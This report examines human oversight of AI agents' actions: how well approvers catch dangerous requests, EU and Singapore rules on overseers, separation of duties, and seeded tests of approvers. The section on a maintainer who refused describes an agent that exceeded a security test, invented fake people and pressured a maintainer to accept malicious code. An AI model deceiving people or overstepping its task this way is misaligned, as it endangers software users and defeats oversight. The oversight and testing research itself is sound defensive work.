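Yan's experiment also gives a reason to doubt that fewer prompts alone would solve the problem. In another group, of 44 people, an AI model let eight actions through and passed ten to each participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, even though it made up most of what they saw.

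### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Anthropic recorded one decision from each tester. Wu, Wermke and colleagues instead surveyed developers about their habits, which makes it possible to compare how the same person treats an agent's code and its actions.

Over five weeks in August and September 2026, the researchers, most of them at North Carolina State University, recruited people who were using coding agents. They found participants through social media, referrals and Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions. Most of the submissions they excluded had taken less than 13 minutes, on a survey designed to take 20 to 30.

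Of developers asked about seven types of action, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.383). The odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), so the careful reviewers' odds of often approving actions without close review could be less than half those of the other developers, or somewhat higher.

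Developers who inspected diffs reported closer review of four types of action:

- reading secrets or other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer, proprietary or regulated data
- changing deployment, infrastructure, database or production settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. People who like to check details may also do so everywhere, in which case telling others to inspect diffs wouldn't make them more careful when approving actions.

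Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents tended to review actions less closely. Similarly, the 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

One possible explanation is that these developers watch what the agent does and interrupt it when necessary, instead of studying each request. Of all respondents, 57% said they monitored agents this way. This could work when a task goes off course slowly, but it is little use against a single command that deletes a database in a second. Alternatively, people who approve freely may run into more problems and learn about the risks that way, or people who know the risks may be more honest about their habits.

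In a survey, developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, and the researchers found no sign that they compensated with more safeguards. These are correlations between self-reported habits, so they can't show causation. The survey also didn't cover commands that developers had allowed in advance. A developer who has already allowed the most routine commands sees a riskier mix of requests than one who hasn't, even if both give the same survey answers.

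### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. An earlier article put the figure at 93%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it.

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect approver would refuse only that one and approve the other 99.9%, a higher share than Claude Code users approve.

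If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves 97% of them refuses 30. A careful user might refuse the dangerous request and 29 harmless ones that didn't fit the task. A careless user might refuse 30 harmless requests that didn't fit the task and approve the dangerous one. Their approval rates would be the same, but the careful user's catch rate would be 100% and the careless user's would be zero.

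More generally, if *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses, then:

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, catching every dangerous request instead of none lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The approval rate therefore mostly reflects how often users refuse harmless requests. Users refuse only 3% of all requests, so the approval rate would prove that they were missing dangerous ones only if more than 3% of requests were dangerous.

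The increase from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but agents may also have become better at choosing commands, or the product may have started requiring approval for different ones.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't accept everything an agent proposes, but plans may also be wrong more often than commands. If half of all plans need changing, a user who rejects 39% is missing some of the bad ones, while a user who approves 97% of commands may still be catching every bad one.

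Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic had that information in its experiment, so the 13.6% figure, despite its limits, is much better evidence of poor review than the 97% figure.

### What training could change

Training can teach approvers to recognise more kinds of danger, but this only helps with the requests they examine. Someone who looks closely at one dangerous request in five can't catch more than 20% of them, however much they know. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5%, which suggests that people's knowledge may be of little use by the end of a session.

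A prompt can quickly make people more attentive. Some of the code reviewers studied by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues missed a flaw but found it once they knew there was one. But nobody can warn an approver just before a dangerous request arrives, and approvers would soon ignore a reminder attached to every request. The Singapore participants' short-lived attention and misplaced confidence suggest that approvers can't rely on a recent failure or a feeling of doubt to keep them alert either.

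Recordings from the Singapore experiment suggest that careful checking involves a lot of pausing. Participants spent about 62% of their time not typing when they fixed a hidden defect, compared with 43% when they missed one. Dissanayake and colleagues think participants may have been reading the code or working through unusual cases during the pauses. An approver who answers each prompt within a second has no time to do either.

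Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations teach people to recognise signs of fatigue, rotate oversight duties and have people keep practising their skills. They also want developers to build deliberate pauses into their products at important points. These proposals draw on research into automation and human-computer interaction, and it isn't clear how much any of them would help approvers catch more dangerous requests.

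Showing approvers what a command will do might help with both knowledge and attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues propose testing whether previews of an action's effects improve approvers' decisions and not just their confidence. In the billing case, a preview could have shown that the role would give its holder full control of the entire account. The finance manager would then have understood the danger without knowing the role's name, and the engineer would have had a reason to stop and read.

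Fewer requests could also leave approvers more time for each one. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, allowing commands automatically inside a sandbox cuts Claude Code prompts by 84%. Yan's results suggest that people may still approve much of what they should refuse, but training has more effect when they have time to look. Suppose training raises the share of dangers an approver recognises in the requests they examine from 50% to 90%. An approver who examines one dangerous request in five would then catch 18% of all dangerous requests instead of 10%, while one who examines four in five would catch 72% instead of 40%.

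## Who has the authority to approve, and what the law requires

An approver who understands a request and reads it closely may still lack the authority to stop it. Authority is the recognised right to allow or refuse an action and to have a refusal enforced. It comes from a person's job or a company rule, and someone can have it without the technical knowledge to judge a request, such as knowing what a cloud role is.

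### An expert without a veto and a manager without the knowledge

Suppose the billing-access request appears on a finance manager's screen while an engineer sits beside them. The engineer sees that the requested role would give away control of the whole account, and says so. The manager has a meeting in five minutes and clicks yes. The engineer is competent and paying attention, but the company has never given engineers any authority over the finance team's agent.

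Suppose the engineer is on holiday. The manager is in charge of billing and has the authority to refuse the request, but can't tell whether it is dangerous. They can safely refuse anything they don't understand, but if they keep doing so, the work will stop and someone will soon press them to approve more.

The engineer needs a veto, and more training wouldn't help. The manager already has a veto but needs advice or a way to hand over the decision.

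An approval prompt hides this problem because it shows everyone the same buttons. If an agent runs with an administrator's credentials, it can probably create another administrator whether or not the person who clicks yes has the authority to make that decision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. That would prevent a finance manager with an ordinary account from creating an administrator through an agent, but it wouldn't restrain a user whose account already has more permissions than their job requires.

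An approver also needs enough authority to refuse under pressure. If they have to justify every refusal to an impatient sales director but never have to justify an approval, they have less authority than their job title suggests.

### Choosing the approver

There are four obvious candidates to approve an agent's action, and each tends to know something that the others don't.

| Approver | What they usually know | What they may not know | Actions that suit them |
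|---|---|---|---|
| The user who set the task | What the agent is supposed to achieve | What else the action affects | Reversible changes to their own files and projects |
| The owner of the affected system | What the system contains and how to restore it | Why the agent needs the change | Changes to live databases, shared code and cloud accounts |
| The person who answers for a loss | How much loss the organisation can accept | What the command does | Payments, public statements and contracts |
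| A security reviewer | How attackers could exploit the action | What the business needs | Access to secrets, new outside software and wide permissions |

The user is the sensible person to approve most requests from a coding agent. They know the purpose of the work and are already present, and a mistake in their own project mostly wastes their own time. The user is no longer the sensible approver when an action affects something other people depend on. For example, a developer can approve deleting their own copy of a branch, but the team that owns the shared server should decide whether to delete the copies there.

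The person who answers for a loss may not be the one who suffers it. If an agent sends customer records to an outside company, a department head may have to explain the decision, but the customers lose their privacy. The department head's willingness to take the risk is therefore a poor reason to approve the transfer, and someone who knows the privacy rules should help decide.

The billing request falls under more than one row. The finance manager set the task, while the cloud team presumably owns the account. The cloud team should decide, because the role affects everything in the account, but it needs to ask the finance manager what access they wanted.

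Companies also separate advice from approval. IMDA's framework includes a case study from the accounting firm PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for responsible use of the application, a technology risk team assesses it and advises on controls, and subject specialists, who can judge the drafts, review and approve them. The case study describes the risk team's job as support and advice, so a company copying the arrangement for riskier agents would have to decide whether that team can also refuse approval.

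### What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act treats competence and authority as separate requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk AI systems (those who use the systems) must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

On a natural reading, each overseer needs all of these, so neither the engineer without a veto nor the manager without the knowledge would qualify. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so a company could argue that a team has the necessary qualities between its members. That argument looks weak if the member who understands the system can't stop it.

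Article 26 doesn't define any of the four terms. Article 14, which covers how providers must design high-risk systems, offers some help. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
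- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The items on understanding and interpretation suggest what competence means, and automation bias is an obvious subject for training. Authority must at least include the right to override or stop the system. A provider can build a stop button, but only the deployer can make sure that an employee may press it without first getting approval from others.

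Support is the vaguest of the terms. It would ordinarily include enough time, access to the relevant information and someone to consult. An approver who has ten minutes a day to review 300 requests has a good argument that their employer isn't providing it, but the wording alone doesn't require a court to agree.

Article 14 calls for oversight that matches a system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, so oversight could take the form of approval prompts, live monitoring or a mixture. The choice matters a lot for an agent, because a right to reverse its output is little help after it has deleted the only copy of a file.

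*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to set a clear standard for when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough, and that testing for compliance will be complex. A company could therefore document its overseers' job titles and training and still not know whether they would catch a dangerous request.

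### Training under Article 4

Article 4 applies more widely, to providers and deployers of all AI systems, including ordinary coding agents. It concerns AI literacy, roughly the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The EU weakened it in 2026.

The old version required organisations to ensure their staff's AI literacy. The amending regulation instead requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's knowledge and the context in which they use AI. Under it, organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

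*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the lawmakers' reasons for changing Article 4, says that strict obligations didn't suit every type of organisation and created an extra burden, especially for smaller companies. That concern is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu. But the change also lets a company comply with Article 4 while someone approves commands they don't understand, as long as the company has taken suitable measures to support their learning.

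### Most coding and office agents are not high-risk

Most coding and office agents are not high-risk systems under the AI Act, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to them. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what they are for, rather than by how much damage one of their actions could do.

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or part of one, or because it has a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within those areas, the Act exempts systems that don't pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

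The EU AI Act's high-risk rules protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which don't usually include a shop's ability to recover its database. A coding agent that could wipe a shop's entire customer database would therefore normally fall outside these rules, while an agent that sifts CVs could fall under them even if it can't change any files.

An ordinary office agent can become high-risk if somebody gives it a different purpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation can become a provider, with all of a provider's duties, by creating an agent to sift CVs or manage employees' performance. It can also become one by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. A personnel department could therefore take on these duties through what seems like a brief experiment.

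According to Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 say that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so an organisation can't avoid that classification by adding an approval prompt. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid it either, because the guidelines assess agents together if they coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

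The high-risk duties also haven't started yet. The Annex III rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for some regulated products where other EU law gives equal or better protection.

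The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Those guidelines could eventually define "necessary competence". Other laws still apply to agents outside the high-risk category. For example, data protection law applies when an agent copies customer records, regardless of who approved the action.

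### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's guidance is much closer to the practical problem, because IMDA wrote it specifically for AI agents. Compliance is voluntary. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's January announcement of the first version, describes it as guidance that recommends measures. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

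The framework recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints". These include high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, irreversible actions such as making a payment, and behaviour that is unusual for the agent. Users can also add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear. It suggests letting people edit a complicated plan before they approve it, since yes or no isn't always the right choice. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require the approver to write down a reason before saying yes or no. In the billing case, an approver who had to write why the user needed full control of the account might have noticed that they had no reason to give.

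The framework recommends blocking an action by default if the approval system fails, if nobody can reach the supervisor, or if the action is of a new type that no approval policy covers. This is sensible when nobody has decided who has authority, since the alternative is to give it to whoever is logged in.

IMDA says overseers should be trained in the common ways agents fail, such as reasoning inconsistently or relying on an outdated policy, and should know that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. The framework treats knowledge of the subject as a separate need. It gives the example of someone who has an agent write software from a description but may lack the engineering expertise to judge the code.

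A recruitment case in the framework shows both kinds of knowledge. The software company X0PA requires human approval for shortlists and final hiring decisions, and teaches users that its agents may misread unusual career paths, so recruiters can check for that mistake and override the agent's recommendation. This is the company's own account of its product, and it includes no measurement of how many bad recommendations recruiters catch.

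IMDA also recommends auditing the approvers. Organisations can track how often people reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whether one person's decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

An auditor can use these measures to decide where to look, but they're easy to misread. A low rejection rate is as hard to interpret as Claude Code's 97% approval rate. An engineer may approve a familiar command in two seconds because they know it well. The person whose decisions stand out may be the only one who reads the requests. The auditor would have to examine the requests before concluding that anyone was doing a bad job.

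The framework gives little guidance on who should approve an agent's actions. Its illustrative list divides responsibilities among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, but doesn't assign the approval of individual actions to any of them. Leaders define permitted uses and the process for escalation, and cybersecurity teams set basic security rules.

### How the rules compare

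Two voluntary documents from 2023 are more specific about competence. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An organisation that adopts it must decide what competence people need if their work affects how its AI performs, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence of it. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends in its AI Risk Management Framework that organisations define, assess and document how they make sure operators are proficient with an AI system.

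| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | How much of each is enough |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, from the same dates | Systems that people can understand, override and stop | Whether a person must approve individual actions |
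| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system, already in force | Measures to support AI literacy | What level anybody should reach |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody | Approval checkpoints, trained overseers and audits | Who should approve which action |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | A decision on the competence needed, and evidence of it | What an approver of agent actions needs to know |
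| NIST's framework | Nobody | Documented processes for operator proficiency | What counts as proficient |

A company with an ordinary coding agent therefore has to work out most of this for itself. The AI Act requires it to support its staff's AI literacy but doesn't specify who may approve a change to a live database. Voluntarily adopting Article 26's requirements would be a good start, because the company would then have to check whether the person who understands the system can also stop it.

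### Separation of duties

Many organisations already limit what one employee can do alone. Separation of duties divides a process so that no one person controls all of it. For example, the employee who enters a supplier's bank details can't also release the payment. A two-person rule requires two people to agree to the same action, such as opening a vault.

Agents can make duties look separate when they aren't. If a user tells an agent to change some code and then approves the change, the agent appears to be the author and the user the reviewer, but the agent was working for the user. A rule against approving one's own code would fail if the software listed the agent as the author and treated the user as an independent reviewer.

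IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tying that identity to a responsible person or department, and recording whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. With this information, the software could detect that the user and the agent are on the same side of the transaction, and send the approval request to somebody else.

Article 14(5) of the AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in camera footage against a database. Deployers can't act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

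Under Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, the two people who check separately can come from the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system. Automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. The rule therefore requires two decisions, but the second person could still agree with a colleague out of habit.

### How much a second reviewer adds

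Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Suppose two reviewers each have that catch rate, either can block a request, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each misses 86.4%, so together they miss about 74.6% (0.864 × 0.864) and catch 25.4%.

In general, if each reviewer has a catch rate of *c*:

combined catch rate = 1 − (1 − *c*)²

That is nearly twice as good as one reviewer, but it still lets through three in four dangerous requests. At this rate, it would take 16 independent reviewers to catch 90%, which is impractical for a company. Two reviewers who each caught 60% would together catch 84%, so improving the reviewers would help far more than adding another inattentive one.

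The assumption that their mistakes are unrelated is also optimistic. Two colleagues may have had the same training, be equally tired by four in the afternoon and read the same misleading description. The second may also see that the first has approved the request and assume that it must be fine. The effect of this can be large:

| What the reviewers do | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|
| Each catches 13.6%, and their mistakes are unrelated | 25.4% |
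| The second catches only 6.8% of what the first allows | 19.5% |
| The second always agrees with the first | 13.6% |
| Each relies on the other, and both fall to 7% | 13.5% |

In the last row, the company pays for two reviewers and gets slightly less than one reviewer's worth of checking. Reviewers who aren't lazy can still produce this result if each looks a little less closely because the other is looking too.

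These are calculations, not measurements of real pairs of approvers. In Anthropic's experiment, people and the program tended to miss the same commands. Two people's misses might overlap even more, but the experiment didn't test that.

A company can make shared mistakes less likely by hiding the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided, and by choosing reviewers who know different things. In the billing case, two cloud engineers might both approve the role because neither knew that the task was read-only. A finance manager and an engineer would between them know both important facts.

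But the manager and the engineer could still get it wrong if they decided separately. The manager could approve because somebody had asked for billing access, and the engineer could approve because the role was real and the command was correct. It would work better if the manager wrote down what access the task needs, the engineer wrote down what the role grants, and they compared the two, because the mismatch would then be hard to miss.

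Requiring two reviewers to approve a request also increases the number of harmless requests that are refused. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they refuse about 5.9%. Given these extra refusals, the second person's time and the wait for their answer, a two-person rule makes sense for wide permissions, large payments and permanent deletions, but very little sense for running tests.

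### The maintainer who refused

A person with the authority to approve an AI agent's action can also block it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents solve cybersecurity challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond the test and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented fake people online and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

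The refusal worked because the fake people could argue, but only the maintainer could accept the code. A project that let any two accounts approve a change would have been more vulnerable, because the agent could have invented both approvers. A two-person rule has to count real people with authority over the project, and an account name doesn't prove that its user is real or has that authority.

The maintainer also differed from someone facing an approval prompt in not being the agent's user and having no task of their own that depended on approval. A developer whose agent has been working for an hour has more reason to let it continue.

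AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters, so the case doesn't show how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use. AISI also isn't yet certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. One maintainer's good refusal doesn't show how many others would have said yes. AISI doesn't treat the outcome as very reassuring. It says the margin was narrow in several of the cases and depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

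## How an approver's competence is tested and kept current

A company that gives someone the authority to refuse dangerous requests still has to find out whether that person would refuse them. If it has good evidence, it can record a qualification, a finding that the person is competent to approve a given class of request. For example, an engineer might be qualified to approve changes to cloud roles but not the deletion of live data.

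Good evidence of an approver's competence is hard to get because dangerous requests are rare, and an approver who misses one may never find out. Organizations may be tempted to rely instead on job titles or certificates, which are easier to check.

### Seven kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it shows about catching dangerous requests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | Somebody once thought the person suited the job | The job covers much more than one class of action |
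| Certificate | The person knew a subject when they qualified | The subject probably didn't include the company's own systems |
| Course record | The person attended | Attending isn't the same as learning |
| Written exam | The person can recognise a danger when they look for one | Candidates know that some answers are dangerous |
| Supervised practice | The person can explain their decisions on real requests | People take more care when a colleague is watching |
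| Rechecked past approvals | The person's routine decisions hold up | The sample may contain nothing dangerous |
| Seeded tests | The person catches imitations during ordinary work | Imitations may be easier to spot than real dangers |

Job titles, certificates and course records are easy to check, but checking them doesn't involve watching the person make decisions. Courses also may not teach what approvers need, judging by the code-review experiment by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues.

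A written exam is better because the candidate has to judge something, such as which of ten commands grants too much access. But the share of dangerous cases is far higher in an exam than in a normal day's work. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, 124 airport screeners took a test of 128 images, half of which contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or explosive material.

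People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, attribute this effect to people becoming readier to answer that there is no threat when threats are rare. A good exam score therefore shows that someone can recognise a danger, but not how often they will notice one among hundreds of ordinary requests.

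During supervised practice, a senior approver can quickly find gaps in a newcomer's knowledge by asking what they checked and why. However, weeks may pass without a dangerous request to practise on.

Rechecking past approvals has the same problem. Suppose 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous and an incompetent approver allows all 1,000. If a colleague rechecks 100 of those approvals at random, the sample has a 59% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones, in which case the approver will look competent. The colleague would do better to pick approvals that involved wide permissions or deletions, and to check the actual effects instead of rereading the agent's description.

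### Why self-rated confidence won't do

Asking approvers how good they are is a bad way to choose them. The Singapore participants were usually confident when they missed a defect.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were useful only for comparing one person's work on different tasks. People who rated themselves highly overall hadn't necessarily checked more than people who rated themselves low. An approver who feels they rushed therefore has a reason to look again, but a manager can't use these ratings to decide which of two people should approve.

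Questionnaires built to predict performance aren't much better. *XRIndex* describes one, developed from a scale for attention to detail, that is meant to predict who will be good at finding threats in X-ray images. Scores on it explained at most 7% of the variation in performance. People who want to become approvers also have a reason to rate themselves highly.

### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

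Many airports test their screeners by projecting a recorded image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a real bag. The system records whether the screener spots it and shows them the result. This feedback is valuable because real threats are too rare to provide it. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, EU rules lead many airports to retrain screeners who score below a minimum, and these screeners can't return to work until they pass a separate test.

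At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners spotted 88% of the projected threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about 34% to be flawed or unrealistic, after the researchers adjusted for the extra missed threats in the sample. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others were placed where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of the images of bags. A screener who learns to spot badly placed images can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

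A high score on projected images also covers only one part of airport security. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites an unnamed source, quoted by ABC News, who said security failed around 80% of the time in an undercover test of US checkpoints. This isn't directly comparable with the 88%, because it comes from another country and the test also covered equipment and procedures. But a company that relies on its approvers' scores could miss a similar gap, because they might catch every seeded prompt while an agent reaches the same database by a route that never triggers a prompt.

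Competence tests are useful only if someone keeps the results. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), looked at how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trains and tests its screeners. GAO found that some airports had not reported required test data between 2009 and 2014, and that TSA officials didn't systematically look for national trends in the results. The TSA had also concluded that the pass rates from one of its undercover programmes were unreliable.

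Airports can reuse a library of weapons to test bag screeners because a gun is forbidden in anyone's hand luggage. A seeded request for an approver has to fit whatever the agent is doing, since an administrator role may be right for one task and wrong for the next. Approvers are also usually trying to get something else done, whereas screening is a screener's main job during a shift.

### Approval rights at Google and NIST's list of skills

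*Software Engineering at Google* (2020), a book by engineers at the company, explains that a code change needs approval from someone who owns that part of the code and from someone with "readability" in the programming language. Readability is an internal certification that a person can write clear code in that language and follow Google's conventions. Engineers earn it by sending their own changes to experienced reviewers, who give comments until they are satisfied with the code.

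Readability certification is a good model for separating knowledge of a system from knowledge of a technique, and it bases the right to approve on samples of real work. But the samples are code the engineer wrote, and reviewers mainly judge its clarity. An engineer could earn readability in Python without anyone testing whether they would notice a script that steals passwords.

NIST's NICE framework lists the tasks involved in cybersecurity work and the knowledge and skills needed to do them. A company could write a similar list for its approvers and use it to decide what to test. For example, someone who approves cloud roles might need to be able to compare a role's permissions with what the user requested. The framework doesn't include tests, and it covers whole areas of cybersecurity work, which is far more than most approvers need to know.

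### Running a seeded test

A seeded test places a harmless imitation of a dangerous request among the real requests an approver reviews. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes seeding requests that are prohibited or unclear in scope, and measuring correct refusals, decision time and the approver's workload.

Published results for people are scarce. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recommends planting flaws to test the staff who review agents' work inside AI companies, and says that nobody has yet run such a test or shared one publicly. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used planted flaws but gave each person only one item, so it could measure the group's catch rate but not any individual's.

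A company that wanted to test its own approvers could do it like this:

1. Choose one class of action on one system, such as granting roles in the main cloud account.
2. Write imitations based on real mistakes. In one of the incidents that Anthropic describes, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A company can copy that pattern using its own file names.
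3. Write a harmless twin for each imitation, such as the same request with a role that really is read-only. An approver who refuses both probably hasn't noticed the difference.
4. Make sure that neither answer can do any damage, for example by changing only the text of the prompt, as Anthropic did. The approver might also call a colleague or shut the agent down, so someone on duty has to know which requests are tests.
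5. Mix the tests with ordinary requests at unpredictable times, including late in a long session.
6. Record the decision, the time it took and the approver's reason. Someone who blocks the administrator role because they dislike the finance team has got the right answer by luck.
7. Tell the approver the result soon afterwards and show them what they could have checked.

Competent approvers can also miss a bad request. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation to exercise independent judgment. If five approvers all miss the same bad request, the company should check the approval prompt before sending anyone for training.

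Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 55 programming students in *To Tab or Not to Tab*. Their tool suggested code one line at a time and sometimes deliberately suggested a line that contradicted the student's goal, such as counting down instead of up. Students who accepted more suggestions with a single key press failed more of these checks, with a strong correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is inevitable, because anyone who accepts every suggestion will accept the planted lines too.

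Students who spent longer looking at suggestions tended to fail fewer checks, though the link was weak. Failing checks was also weakly related to how well the students' finished programs worked (a correlation of −0.17). Planted errors may therefore be good at detecting careless acceptance but measure little else. A company that wants to know whether approvers understand cloud roles needs planted errors that only someone who understands those roles would catch.

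### Distrust, gaming and interruption

Approvers may feel that their employer is trying to trick them. Hutchison and colleagues didn't warn the students about the planted suggestions, and their university's ethics board approved the deception. An employer has less excuse for secrecy, because it can tell approvers that it runs tests without saying when. It can also promise that a single miss will lead to practice, not punishment, which is fair because one miss is very weak evidence about anyone's competence.

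Approvers may also game the tests by warning each other, learning to recognise the test requests, or refusing anything that looks slightly odd. A company can make this harder by using each test request once, giving people different versions, and counting the harmless requests they refuse, but it probably can't eliminate the problem. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so seeded tests plausibly overstate how much people catch in real life.

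Answering 29 tests at two minutes each would take an approver only about an hour. Writing the tests would take much longer, because each has to fit a real task.

How often to test is a harder question. Airports insert fake threats into X-ray images partly so that screeners see threats more often, in the hope that they will then find more of the real ones. A company could test its approvers the same way, but the results would show how they perform when they expect dangerous actions to be frequent. If the company later tested less, approvers might catch a smaller share of dangerous actions, and it would have fewer results from which to notice the decline.

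### How many tests are enough?

Suppose an approver catches 18 of 20 dangerous requests seeded as a test. The score is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the approver could be missing anywhere from almost none to almost a third of dangerous requests.

To show that an approver's catch rate is above 90%, the company has to rule out luck. Someone whose true catch rate is exactly 90% will catch *n* test requests in a row with a probability of 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 requests and 4.7% for 29. An approver therefore has to catch at least 29 in a row to give 95% confidence, or 45 of 46 if the company allows one miss.

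| Catch rate to show with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |

These numbers hold only if each test is independent and the company decides in advance how many to run. If it keeps testing someone until they get 29 right in a row, even a mediocre approver will eventually pass.

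A perfect run is also a harsh requirement, because the company would turn away most approvers who truly catch 95% of dangerous requests. Each of them has only a 23% chance of catching all 29.

The numbers are worse for small teams. Five people who each approve four classes of action would need 580 tests to get 29 per person in each class. At one test per person per class each week, that would take almost seven months, and the agent may be running on a different model by then.

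A small team can still learn from a handful of tests, because it takes fewer tests to show that an approver is bad than to show that one is good. An approver with a true catch rate of 90% would miss three or more out of five less than 1% of the time, so three misses are a strong reason to stop that person approving that class of action until they have practiced more. Catching all five is encouraging but only shows a catch rate above 50%.

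The team can also pool its results. If five people take six tests each and catch 27 of the 30, the team's catch rate is probably between 73% and 98%. But pooling could hide a problem with one person, since four approvers might have caught everything while the fifth missed three out of six.

### Scoring refusals of harmless requests

An approver can catch 29 dangerous requests in a row by refusing everything, so the company also has to count the harmless requests they refuse. The harmless twins are useful for this count because their correct answers are known, whereas it may be unclear whether an approver was right to refuse a real request.

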